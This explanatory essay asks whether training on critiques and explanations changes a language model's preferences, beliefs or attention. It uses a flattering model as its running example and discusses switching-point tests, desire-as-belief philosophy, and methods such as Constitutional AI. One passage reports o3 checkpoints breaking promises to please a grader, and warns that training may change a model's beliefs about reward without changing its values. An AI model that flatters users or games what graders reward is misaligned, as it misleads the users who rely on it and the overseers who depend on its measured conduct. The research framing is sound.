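# Whether Critiques and Explanations in Training Change What a Model Prefers, or Only What It Believes

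## Beliefs, preferences and attention in a trained model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer as an assistant. Much of this further training now uses text about conduct: critiques (what is wrong or right with a particular answer), explanations (why an action, answer or rule is right), and documents that set out the thinking behind a model's rules.

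Models often behave differently after training on critiques or explanations. The same change in behaviour can occur because the model now ranks outcomes differently, or because it ranks them as before but has new beliefs about the facts, such as what users want or which answers earn a high score. A developer who cannot tell which has happened cannot predict what the model will do once the facts change. Most of the evidence concerns explanations and documents, while researchers have tested critiques of a model's own answers mainly for their effect on task performance.

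### Imitation, comparison and reinforcement

Training starts with imitation. Developers collect a very large body of text, have the model predict each next word, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the word that actually followed becomes more probable. They then repeat the procedure on a smaller set of demonstrations of the behaviour they want. The procedure treats all text the same way, with no distinction between facts and values. It makes the words of a sentence more probable whether the sentence is about the boiling point of water or the importance of honesty.

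A second method uses comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers commonly fit a separate model to many such judgments so that it can score any new answer, and then train the language model towards answers that score well. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) starts from the point that a comparison conveys only limited information about what people prefer, since it records which answer was judged better but not why.

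In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be the scoring model just described, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The scores are enough to do this, so the model doesn't have to see the grader's reasons.

### What a critique contains that a score does not

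*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how information is lost when critiques are converted to scalar rewards. One critic finds an answer correct but repetitive, another finds an answer concise but full of typing errors, and both critiques may become a reward of 0.8. The two answers need different corrections, but the reward doesn't specify either one.

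Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, quantify how much more a learner can get from detailed feedback than from a simple verdict. Their learner must find a hidden chain of reasoning steps, and they measure roughly how many attempts it can make while the feedback still leaves the value of the next attempt uncertain. For a chain of five steps with ten candidates each, the measure is on the order of 10 to the fifth power, or 100,000, if the learner hears only whether the whole chain is right. It falls to the order of 50 if the learner hears which step went wrong first, to about 5 if it also hears the correction, and to a constant if it sees the full solution. The learner reads the feedback as it goes and its weights stay fixed, so these figures describe the information in the feedback and don't show how much of it training would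 move into the weights.

Extra content may also not be the only reason critiques help. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), researchers asked models to use a critique to revise their answers to training problems they had failed in all four attempts after reinforcement learning. Step-by-step critiques led to some successful repairs, but so did critiques that gave only a verdict of right or wrong, which contains no more information than a score. The experiment is about solving problems, so it has no bearing on what the models prefer.

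A critique can carry several kinds of content at once. Suppose a user shows a model a weak business plan and asks for its opinion, and the model praises the plan. A grader might give the answer 2 out of 10. A critic might write that the user is about to invest their savings on the strength of this answer, that people who ask for an opinion rarely take offence at an honest one, and that a moment of hurt matters less than losing their savings. The first remark points to a feature of the situation, the second makes a factual claim, and the third ranks one outcome above another. If the model is candid from then on, any of the three could have caused the change.

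### The three terms

A model's *belief* is what it treats as true, as shown by what it asserts and how its choices change when the facts change. This definition leaves open whether a program believes anything in a fuller sense, but it does require some regularity in the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for this regularity. They asked nine models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, who the werewolf is in a game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment came out. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly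 about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They were much worse for weak models. The word "belief" is therefore safe enough for current frontier systems on problems of this kind, but doubtful for the small models that many experimenters use because they are cheap to train.

A *preference* is how a model ranks outcomes or actions when its beliefs about the facts are held fixed. (On one view, preferences are themselves a sort of belief, which the next section discusses.) Beliefs must be held fixed because people use "prefer" for both actions and outcomes. Someone who takes an umbrella after hearing a forecast of rain now prefers carrying it to leaving it at home, but they dislike getting wet as much as before. Their switch would count here as a change of preference only if it still occurred when the forecast stayed the same. A *value* is a preference that covers many domains.

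*Attention* here means which features of a situation affect the model's output, not the component of the same name in the transformer, the standard design for language models. Sometimes irrelevant features affect the output. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing among investment portfolios often weighted identical portfolios differently when the experimenters changed the labels or the order. Models can also overlook features that should matter, though the evidence on this has changed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) placed the morally relevant facts of a case among irrelevant details and found several leading models significantly worse than people at identifying them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases with and without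 distracting text. The distractions changed how many features the models listed but left the substance of the lists much the same. Both studies scored what models write when asked for the relevant features. A good list is weak evidence of attention in this sense, because a model may list a feature and then act as if it were absent.

### Why one choice fits many accounts

Economists faced this problem when they tried to infer what people care about from what they choose, because choices also depend on beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski gives his proposers one of two aims, to maximise their own payoff or to weigh both players'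 payoffs equally, and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six combinations lead to an offer of exactly half, and in two of those four the proposer is purely selfish but fears that a lower offer would be refused.

We can treat the flattering model the same way. Suppose it assigns a value of 4 to candour, −10 to upsetting the user, and 0 to flattery, which upsets nobody. If it believes that candour will upset the user with probability 0.6, the expected value of candour is 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the model flatters.

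Suppose developers now train the model on critiques, and it becomes candid. The critiques may have lowered the model's estimated probability of upset to 0.2, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. Or they may have left that estimate unchanged and lowered the weight the model gives to upset to 3, which gives 4 − 1.8 = 2.2. Either change makes the model candid by almost the same margin, so further conversations with similar users, however many, will not show which one occurred.

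A change in the facts will distinguish the two models. If both are told that this user will certainly be upset, candour is worth 4 − 10 = −6 to the model with the new belief, which flatters again, and 4 − 3 = 1 to the model with the new preference, which stays candid. The information replaces the belief that training changed, so any remaining difference in behaviour must come from something else.

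However, a test in which upset is certain can miss a smaller change of preference. If the critiques had lowered the penalty for upset from 10 to 5, the model would be candid in training (4 − 3 = 1) but flatter under certainty (4 − 5 = −1), as would the model whose belief changed. It is better to measure the switching point, the probability of upset above which the model flatters. This equals the value of candour divided by the penalty for upset. The untrained model's switching point is 4/10, or 0.4, and a change of belief doesn't alter it. A change of preference that produces candour at a believed probability of 0.6 must have raised it above 0.6. A test at even odds of upset would therefore distinguish the two cases, because the model with the new belief would flatter (4 − 5 = −1) and the model whose penalty fell to 5 would be candid (4 − 2.5 = 1.5).

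Real models are noisier than this. Smolin and Wilder estimated such switching points for decisions where the prompt set the stakes. The strongest model they plotted switched close to where the stakes implied. Weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the wording, often higher ones when the same decision was framed as a bet. A tester who finds that the switching point has moved should first check whether rewording the prompt moves it just as far.

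### When the model already knew and already cared

A critique can make a model candid in a third way, by changing what it attends to. Suppose a model already believes the probability of upset is only 0.2, and values candour at 4 and upset at −10. If it took everything into account, it would be candid, because the total is 4 − 2 = 2. But suppose it gives the user's reliance on the answer, which is what makes candour valuable, only a quarter of its full weight. The total is then 1 − 2 = −1, and the model flatters. A critique that makes the user's reliance count in full produces candour without changing the model's beliefs or preferences.

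Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, in *Revealed Attention*, give the human version. A person looking only at the first page of search results may choose y although they prefer x, because x was on the second page. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, puts belief, preference and attention into one formula for the perceived value of an option:

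u = Σₖ vₖ [θₖ âₖ + (1 − θₖ) āₖ]

Here vₖ is how much the chooser cares about feature k, âₖ is the believed level of that feature, θₖ is the attention it receives, between 0 and 1, and āₖ is the default level that stands in for a neglected feature. When the default is zero, a feature that gets no attention drops out of the sum. Attention is easy to mistake for preference because vₖ and θₖ multiply each other. A feature worth 4 at quarter attention affects choices exactly as a feature worth 1 at full attention does.

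Conlon avoided this problem with an experiment in which he knew the preferences, because every feature of the options converted into cash. He told participants the value of one feature and that it had been picked at random. Most of them already knew the value. Their responsiveness to the feature still rose by 69% on average, and by 77% among those who demonstrably knew it beforehand, while their response to the other features fell by about 10%. In another round, participants could choose an option that included a lottery, and they put their chance of winning at 27% on average when it was close to 10%. Telling them the true odds made the option more popular by 5.1 percentage points, so an observer who looked only at beliefs and choices would have wrongly concluded that they preferred a lower chance of winning. The message had drawn their attention to the lottery, and a message that described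 the lottery without giving the odds raised the option's popularity even more, by 9.1 points.

These percentages come from people playing for cash and may not hold for language models, but the same method can be used. A researcher can give the *untrained* model a one-line reminder of the neglected feature, such as a note that the user will act on the answer. If it then behaves like the trained model, it already had the belief and the preference, and training more likely changed its attention. Telling the trained model that upset is certain would not distinguish a change in attention from a change in belief, because the model would go back to flattery in both cases (4 − 10 = −6).

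A tester should word the reminder carefully, because an order such as "Be candid" tests obedience. Even a neutral reminder may hint at what the user or a grader wants, and any change in behavior would then come from a change in belief, so the tester should also try reminders of features that are irrelevant to the case.

Asking a model whether it noticed something is also not enough to show that it attends to it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a small grid with walls correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. By the definition used here, the model does not attend to a wall that it can report but that does not affect its move. The paper treats the step from beliefs and preferences to action as a separate mechanism that can fail by itself. Across 3,194 decisions,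 the value that the model lost by acting against its own estimated beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when it reasoned before moving. The estimate of what the model valued was rough (it predicted 45% of unseen moves, with four directions to choose from), so the finding that the loss fell is more reliable than the size of the drop.

### The three hypotheses

Experiments on large models give some support to all three accounts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy on machine-written documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with the roles reversed. In a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing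 the job, a copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. Documents about what others reward were thus enough to nearly reverse the behaviour. For a copy from early in the run the figures were 40% and 24%, both well below its rate before it saw any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient regardless of who was said to prefer it, which is an effect on attention. They also warn that training such a model out of bad behaviour may change its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting without changing its preferences.

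When critiques or explanations change what a model does, later tests are needed to distinguish between the three hypotheses, and more than one may be true of a given training run.

According to the *belief hypothesis*, the text changed what the model treats as true about the world, its graders or itself. If this is right, the new behaviour should disappear when the model learns that the facts are different, and the switching point should stay where it was.

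The *preference hypothesis* is that the text changed how the model ranks outcomes or actions. If so, the switching point should move, and the trained and untrained models should differ even when both hold the same beliefs and take the relevant features into account.

The *attention hypothesis* is that the training text changed which features affect the model's output. If so, a short reminder of the relevant feature, containing no new facts or instructions, should make the untrained model behave like the trained one.

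## Whether a change of values is a kind of change of belief

The belief hypothesis and the preference hypothesis are alternatives only if beliefs and preferences are different things. Someone could object that preferring candour is the same as believing that candour is better. No critique could then change the preference without changing a belief, and the question would be badly posed. Philosophers and AI researchers have taken several positions on this, which differ in practice over what a tester must hold fixed before calling a change in behaviour a change of preference.

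### Direction of fit

In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) attribute to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, the view that a belief never rationally requires a matching desire, or the reverse. On this view, a person who knew every fact about a famine and did not care would have made no mistake in reasoning.

Modern Humeans often explain the difference between belief and desire as one of *direction of fit*. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote Elizabeth Anscombe's standard illustration. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the purchases, the record is wrong, but if the list doesn't match them, the shopper has made the mistake. A belief is like the record because it should fit the world, and a desire is like the list because the world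 should be made to fit it.

Michael Smith, a defender of Hume, turned the metaphor of direction of fit into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. Smith argued from this that only desires can supply goals, since a goal is something the world has to fit. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reply that one state could have both directions of fit if they attach to different contents. For example, a single state could be both the belief that racism is wrong, which has to fit the world, and the accompanying desire for less racism, which the world has to fit. Smith can still say that we can explain behaviour without such states, but that is a weaker argument.

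According to Smith, a belief, unlike a desire, is supposed to disappear when the person perceives something contrary to it. Sobel and Copp object that such a perception doesn't dislodge a belief unless the person accepts the perception as accurate. For example, an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. Adding acceptance to the definition would make it circular, because accepting a perception as accurate is already a belief. Sobel and Copp also describe a fan, Sue, who wants her football team to win until it starts losing and then supports another one. Her desire disappears in the face of contrary facts, as only a belief is supposed to.

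The test in the previous section, which tells a candid model that this user will certainly be upset, relies on the difference that Smith describes. A tester can accept the circularity because the aim isn't to define belief, but both cases can produce wrong results. If critiques changed only the model's belief about whether users will be upset, and the model doesn't believe what we tell it, it will stay candid and we will wrongly conclude that it has a new preference. To check for this, the tester can ask the model in the same conversation how likely the user is to be upset, or offer it a bet on that. Sue's case produces the opposite error, in which a real but fragile preference looks like a belief. To detect this, the tester can tell the model facts that have no bearing on the user's feelings, such as that most assistants flatter, and see whether it stops being candid just as easily.

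Humeans can accept that critiques change preferences, but some deny that reasoning alone could change them. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu holds that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. On this view, an explanation of why candour is right could persuade a model only by appealing to something it already wanted, such as the user's welfare. But a training step adjusts weights and need not resemble reasoning. It might change a preference the way illness changes an appetite. A researcher could compare training on explanations that appeal to what a model already values with training on explanations that don't. If only the first kind changed the model's preferences, that would fit Sinhababu's principle. If both did, it would show that training on explanations can create a preference that isn't based on anything the model already valued, but it wouldn't refute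 Sinhababu, because the change might not have happened through reasoning.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis begins *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) with a case that seems to count against Hume. A department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is none of these things but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane against all your inclinations because you believe that appointing him would be good. Lewis answers that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that Humeans never said only warm desires could move us.

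He then gives his opponent a precise thesis to defend. Write V(A) for how strongly an agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, P for its degrees of belief, and Å for the proposition that A would be good. The *Desire-as-Belief* thesis is that, for every A and every rational agent,

V(A) = P(Å)

If this were right, changing what an agent wants would just be changing what it believes to be good. Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with *conditionalisation*, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, when an agent learns E, its new probability for each proposition is its earlier probability for that proposition given E.

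Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, lay out the simplest of Lewis's proofs. It needs one further assumption, *Invariance*, that learning A is true doesn't change V(A), the desirability of A. If V(A) stays the same when the agent learns A, then by Desire-as-Belief P(Å), the probability that A is good, must stay the same too. P(Å) must therefore equal the probability that A is good *given* A. In other words, A and Å must be independent, and they must remain so whatever else the agent learns.

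They don't remain so. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job. Suppose you give A a probability of 1/2, give the claim that A is good a probability of 1/2, and treat the two as independent. A colleague who knows the truth about both tells you that at least one of them is true.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
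| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that his appointment would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, but it is still 1/2 given that he gets the job. By Desire-as-Belief, you now desire his appointment to degree 2/3, and when you learn that he has been appointed, you must desire it to degree 1/2, which violates Invariance. Hájek and Pettit point out that replacing strict equality with rough equality or proportionality doesn't help, because the two sides can differ greatly and either can be the larger.

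Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that Lewis assumes Å is the same proposition however the agent's mind changes. If "A is good" means roughly "I approve of A" when the agent says it, then the proposition changes with the agent's attitudes, and it may change in just the way needed to keep both sides of the equation equal. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy a way to save the view to count for much. It also makes disagreement hard to explain. If I call Meane's appointment good and you call it bad, each of us has only reported an attitude, and we don't seem to have disagreed. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to argue about.

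Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance instead. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be. The more certain you already are that you will survive the day, the less welcome the news that you will, and if you are fully certain, it is not news at all. Desirability in this sense must change as A becomes more probable, so Invariance contradicts the theory Lewis used. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also argues that the proof is unsound, though he says most critics have accepted it and disputed only its implications. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* offers two other replies, either adopting a version of causal decision theory or holding that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents. No current language model is such an agent, so even a sound proof would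 leave open whether a model's preferences follow its beliefs about what is good.

A separate objection from Bradley and Stefánsson is more useful for judging critiques. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard, and you want both saved about twice as much as you want one saved. Your degree of belief that saving Ann would be good is already close to 1, so your degree of belief that saving both would be good can't be twice as high. The strength of a belief that something is good therefore doesn't measure how good it is. Likewise, a critique could make a model certain that candour is good and that upsetting people is bad without establishing which matters more, and the model could go on flattering.

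Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) avoids this by equating the strength of a desire with expected goodness. Suppose a model thinks candour is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, so it desires candour to degree 4. If an explanation raises the probability of the higher value to 3/4, the model then desires candour to degree 5. Broome argues that this view is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, provided that the contents of propositions about value are not fixed.

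Broome's account allows us to say that the model has changed both a belief and a preference, and to that extent the dispute is about words. For the definition of preference used here, we hold fixed the model's beliefs about facts such as whether the user will be upset, what the grader rewards and what people want, but not its beliefs about whether candour is good. If we also held beliefs about goodness fixed, then on Broome's account no rational agent's preferences could ever change.

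What a model says about value can still differ from what it chooses. A researcher could train a model on text saying that candour matters more than hurt feelings, then record what the model says about candour and how probable upset must be before it starts to flatter. If its statements change but that threshold doesn't, the training changed only what the model says about value, which would count against the preference hypothesis. If both change, the result supports the preference hypothesis but doesn't decide between Hume and his critics. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, a Humean can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together, so long as the link isn't necessary for everybody.

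### Values as estimates of something fixed

Some AI alignment researchers go further and treat values as something an agent learns about. They think a person has an estimate of their own values and revises it much as they revise other beliefs, using feelings of reward and disappointment as evidence. They accept that values can change, but think most apparent changes are improvements in the estimate. On this view, someone who no longer thinks they want to be a lawyer has usually discovered that they never did, rather than stopped wanting it.

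Critics reply that such a person has learned about the law. If you try a food for the first time and like it, you have found out how it tastes, and it is hard to see what fact would settle whether you "always" liked it. Critics also point out that we have to decide which evidence to discard. Suppose someone who loves singing finds it pointless while ill. We can say that the illness misled them about what they value, or that they value singing only when well. Both descriptions fit everything they feel and do, so no further evidence would settle which is right.

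Defenders of the view answer that an agent can model itself as having fixed values whether or not it has them. The question then becomes how the agent treats evidence, which we can test. An agent estimating a fixed quantity should revise its estimate if the evidence turns out to be unreliable. After critiques have led a model to give upset less weight, we could show it that the critic assigned praise and blame at random. The model should return most of the way to its old switching point if it had treated the critiques as evidence, but it has no reason to if its values simply changed.

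Another possible test is to train models on the same documents about values in two different orders, since a good estimator reaches the same answer whichever evidence comes first. Language models may be sensitive to order even when they learn plain facts, so the test would need a control, such as a factual claim taught with the same number of documents in the same two orders. If order mattered much more for values than for facts, that would be evidence that training does not change values the way it changes estimates.

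We can often predict a model's behaviour equally well whether we describe training as changing its values or its beliefs. A model that gives avoiding upset a weight of 10 before training and 3 after will make the same choices whether we say that its values changed or that its estimate of them did. The two descriptions differ only in what they imply about how new evidence would affect the model.

### Agents that are uncertain about their reward

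In the designs considered so far, an agent acts on its own values or on its estimate of them. Engineers can also build an agent whose only aim is to satisfy another person's values, which it is uncertain about. Such an agent treats anything it is told about right and wrong as evidence about that person's values.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, work out how this evidence behaves. A guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has features such as colour and spots, and its reward is the sum of the values of its features:

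R(a, w) = wᵀφ(a)

Here φ(a) lists the features that mushroom a has, and w lists what each feature is worth. The guide knows w and the tourist doesn't. An *instruction* tells the tourist to take a particular mushroom. If the patch doesn't have that mushroom, the tourist picks at random. A *description* gives the value of one feature, for instance that blue is worth −2, and applies to every patch the tourist visits.

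Which of them is better depends on how long the tourist will be choosing without help. Sumers and colleagues call the number of choices the horizon, H, and score an utterance as

U = (1/H) × (reward in the present patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in future patches)

When the horizon H is 1, only the present patch counts, and instructions do best. As H grows, descriptions do better. In the simulation, a guide with a long horizon described the value of green instead of talking about the best mushroom in view, because green mattered most in other patches, though it didn't matter for choosing a mushroom in the first.

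A listener can also use Bayesian inference to estimate the guide's values from what the guide chose to say. For each possible w, the listener estimates how likely a guide with those values would be to make the utterance, and favours the values that make it likely. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of this patch, so the listener should generalise cautiously, whereas a description suggests that the guide had later patches in mind.

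Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who gave 2,772 pieces of advice. Nearly all of them used both instructions and descriptions, mostly instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. A listener that took the advice literally earned an average of 0.79 in future patches, while one that inferred both the guide's values and the guide's horizon earned 0.94. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned less than this, 0.83 and 0.91, which illustrates the approach's main weakness, that a listener with a wrong picture of the speaker draws wrong conclusions about what the speaker values. The listener that knew the true horizon earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, because real people didn't follow the theory exactly.

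The guides spoke before the tourist chose, so these results concern explanations and instructions more than critiques of what the tourist did. It is also unclear whether training on explanations makes a language model generalise as this listener does. A later section describes a relevant experiment on preferences among cheeses.

Agents of this kind expose a gap in the switching-point test. Suppose the flattering model cares only about serving its developers. It thinks there is a 0.8 probability that they put the harm of upset at 10 and a 0.2 probability that they put it at 3, so it uses the average, 8.6. Candour is worth 4, and at a 0.6 chance of upset the total is 4 − 0.6 × 8.6 = −1.16, so the model flatters. It then reads a critique saying that a moment of hurt matters less than a person's savings. It considers this critique sixteen times likelier to come from developers who put the harm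 at 3 than from developers who put it at 10. This raises its probability for 3 from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the average to 4.4. With the chance of upset still at 0.6, the total is now 4 − 0.6 × 4.4 = 1.36, and the model is candid.

Its switching point has moved from 4/8.6, about 0.47, to 4/4.4, about 0.91. By the test in the previous section this is a change of preference, but only the model's belief about the developers has changed. The tester therefore has to hold two beliefs fixed, the chance of upset and what the developers want. If we tell the model that its developers rate the harm of upset at 10, and it accepts this, its switching point should drop to 0.4. If the model itself had come to care less about upset, its switching point would not change.

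In agents built to Sumers and colleagues' design, critiques cannot change preferences, because the aim of serving someone else is fixed and language only supplies the details of that aim. Ordinary language models have no such aim built in, and whether training has given them something like it is an empirical question. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues on o3 suggest that beliefs about other people's wishes can strongly affect what a model does, though they had much less effect in the copy from early in training.

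### The preferences of a persona

The preferences we measure could also belong to a character the model writes as. A language model learns from text by many writers, and to predict the next word it has to infer who is writing. It can continue a letter in the same tone, whether cruel or kind. On the *persona account*, training a model to be an assistant mainly makes it write as one character, the assistant, and what we call the model's preferences are that character's.

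If this is right, learning facts about the character it plays can change how a model behaves. An actor who learns that his character is secretly in debt will play him differently, though the actor's own wishes haven't changed. Similarly, a model that learns from documents that "this assistant cares more about honesty than about being liked" may begin to write honest answers, because that is what such an assistant would write. The network's new belief about the character and the character's new preference may be two descriptions of the same change.

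That would make explanations and synthetic documents an efficient way to shape preferences. Critiques could work by the same route, since a critic who tells an assistant that flattery was beneath it is also describing the assistant's character. But a model can know about a character without acting as that character, just as it can describe Iago without scheming. It may treat what it reads about "Claude" as information about someone else. A later section reports on a gap between the views a model attributes to Claude and those it states as its own.

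A deeper objection to the persona account is that training does not have to work through a character. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable regardless of which character would have written them, and enough of it may build habits that no character in the training text has. A defender can reply that reinforcement has selected a new character who cares about scores. But unless the account limits which characters are available, this reply fits any behaviour, and the account predicts nothing.

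The view that a change of values is a kind of change of belief does make predictions if we restrict it to characters described in the training text. A researcher could write documents about two fictional assistants, one candid and one anxious to please, train a single model on both sets, and ask it to answer under each name. If the model's switching point changes with the name, then learning what a character values was enough to make the model act on those values. If the model describes the two characters correctly but behaves the same way under both names, it has the beliefs, but something else determines its behavior.

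Researchers can also test whether a candid assistant's new preference depends on a belief about itself by telling the model that the documents described it wrongly and that it cares most about not giving offence. A return to flattery would suggest that the preference depended on the belief, but it might equally mean that the model took the correction as an instruction to play a different character. A copy that learned candour from demonstrations alone, without any description of its character, can serve as a control. If the same message makes that copy flatter just as much, the message is working as an instruction, and the flattery is not evidence of what the documents taught.

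## How critiques and explanations enter training

Each training step makes some piece of text more probable after some prompt. A critique can be that text, part of the prompt, or neither, in which case it affects training only because someone used it to rewrite an answer. The same critique can teach a model different things depending on which of these a developer chooses.

Suppose a user writes that their company's sales rose 40% last year and asks whether to hire ten people. The attached accounts show a 14% rise. The model replies that ten hires make sense given that growth, and a critic writes, "You agreed with the user although the figure was wrong." This critique contains a fact (the figure was wrong) and a description of what the model did (it agreed). The word "although" also implies that the error should have counted for more than agreement.

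| Method | Prompt | Text that training makes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | The user's message | The corrected answer |
| Condition on feedback | The critique and the user's message | The original, flattering answer |
| Distil answers written after feedback | The user's message | The corrected answer, if it scores better than the first attempts |
| Predict the critique | The user's message and the flattering answer | The critique |
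| Explain inside the answer | The user's message | The corrected answer and the reason for it |
| Train on synthetic documents | None | Articles and memos that present the critic's point as true |

In the formulas below, x is the user's message, y the model's first answer, c the critique and y′ the revised answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to message x.

### Revising the answer and imitating the revision

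The simplest method uses the critique to produce a better answer and then discards it. In the version that Scheurer and colleagues call imitation learning from language feedback, a model answers a prompt and a person writes a critique of the answer. A model that has both in its prompt writes several revisions, and a model also picks the revision that best incorporates the critique. The developers then fine-tune the original model to give that revision in response to the original prompt alone, which means maximising

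log π(y′ | x)

The critique c doesn't appear in this formula, so it can affect the weights only through the revision.

Scheurer and colleagues derive the formula from the more general aim of making an answer's probability grow exponentially with its quality. To simplify, they assume all revisions were equally likely to be proposed and count only the best one for each prompt. They measure quality as the probability that a language model outputs "yes" when asked whether the revision incorporates the feedback. A revision that follows a mistaken critique more closely therefore scores higher, so a mistaken critique produces a mistaken training target.

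In Scheurer and colleagues' main experiment, annotators wrote 5,000 critiques of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, each describing the summary's most important shortcoming. The researchers then fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on summaries revised using these critiques. Human judges preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a copy fine-tuned on human summaries and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries, with standard errors of 1.7 points. Scheurer and colleagues also report good results for code generation, from a companion paper by Chen and others, and these, like the summarization results, measure task performance.

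Much of each critique was lost before training began. The selected revisions fixed the main problem the critique raised 57.4% of the time, and revisions picked at random fixed it 49.6% of the time. Revisions by a model that had not seen the critique still fixed the same problem 30.8% of the time, so the critique added only about 19 percentage points to the rate for randomly picked revisions. Smaller models could hardly use feedback. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. Current models should lose less, but an experimenter who finds that critiques had no effect should first check whether the revisions reflected them.

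In the sales example, the revision might be, "The accounts show growth of 14%, not 40%, so ten hires may be too many." A model could learn to write such answers because it now checks quoted figures against attachments, because it believes users welcome corrections, or because it prefers accuracy to agreement.

A revision can also contain information that the model couldn't have had. If the user had attached no accounts and only the critic knew the true figure, training would push the model to contradict users without evidence. The model might learn to assume that users' figures are usually wrong, which a tester could mistake for a new preference for accuracy. The tester can avoid this by training only on cases where the prompt contains the evidence the critic used.

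Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, applied this method without human critics. They gave a model trained only to be helpful 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They then asked the model to critique its own answer under a principle drawn at random from 16, and to rewrite the answer. After four rounds, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a model judging which of two answers better satisfied a principle. In one version the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, but training used only its choice, expressed as a probability.

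Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary. They had models of several sizes revise harmful answers with and without writing a critique first, and a separate model, trained on human judgments, scored the revisions for harmlessness. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

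This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It dates from 2022 and scored the revisions themselves, not models trained on them. The instruction to revise also asked the model to remove harmful content, so a critique that found the content harmful could add little. But a critique that identifies a wrong figure may give the model information that a general instruction to improve the answer does not.

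Part of a critique can enter the training data if the revision repeats it. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the revised answer gives the same reason for not doing it. Training on this answer makes the model more likely to give both the refusal and the reason.

Crowdworkers then compared the trained assistants for helpfulness and harmlessness. These comparisons come closer to measuring values than summary scores do, but they still measure behavior, which could reflect a model's beliefs about graders rather than its values.

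### Putting the feedback in the prompt

Developers can also keep the critique and place it in the prompt. They collect answers along with the feedback each one received, and train the model to produce the answer when it is given the feedback and the original prompt. The loss is

−log π(y | x, c)

When a model trains on answers paired with comments, bad answers are useful too, because they teach the model which answers go with which comments. Once the model is in use, the developer puts praise in the prompt, and the model produces the kind of answer that would have earned it.

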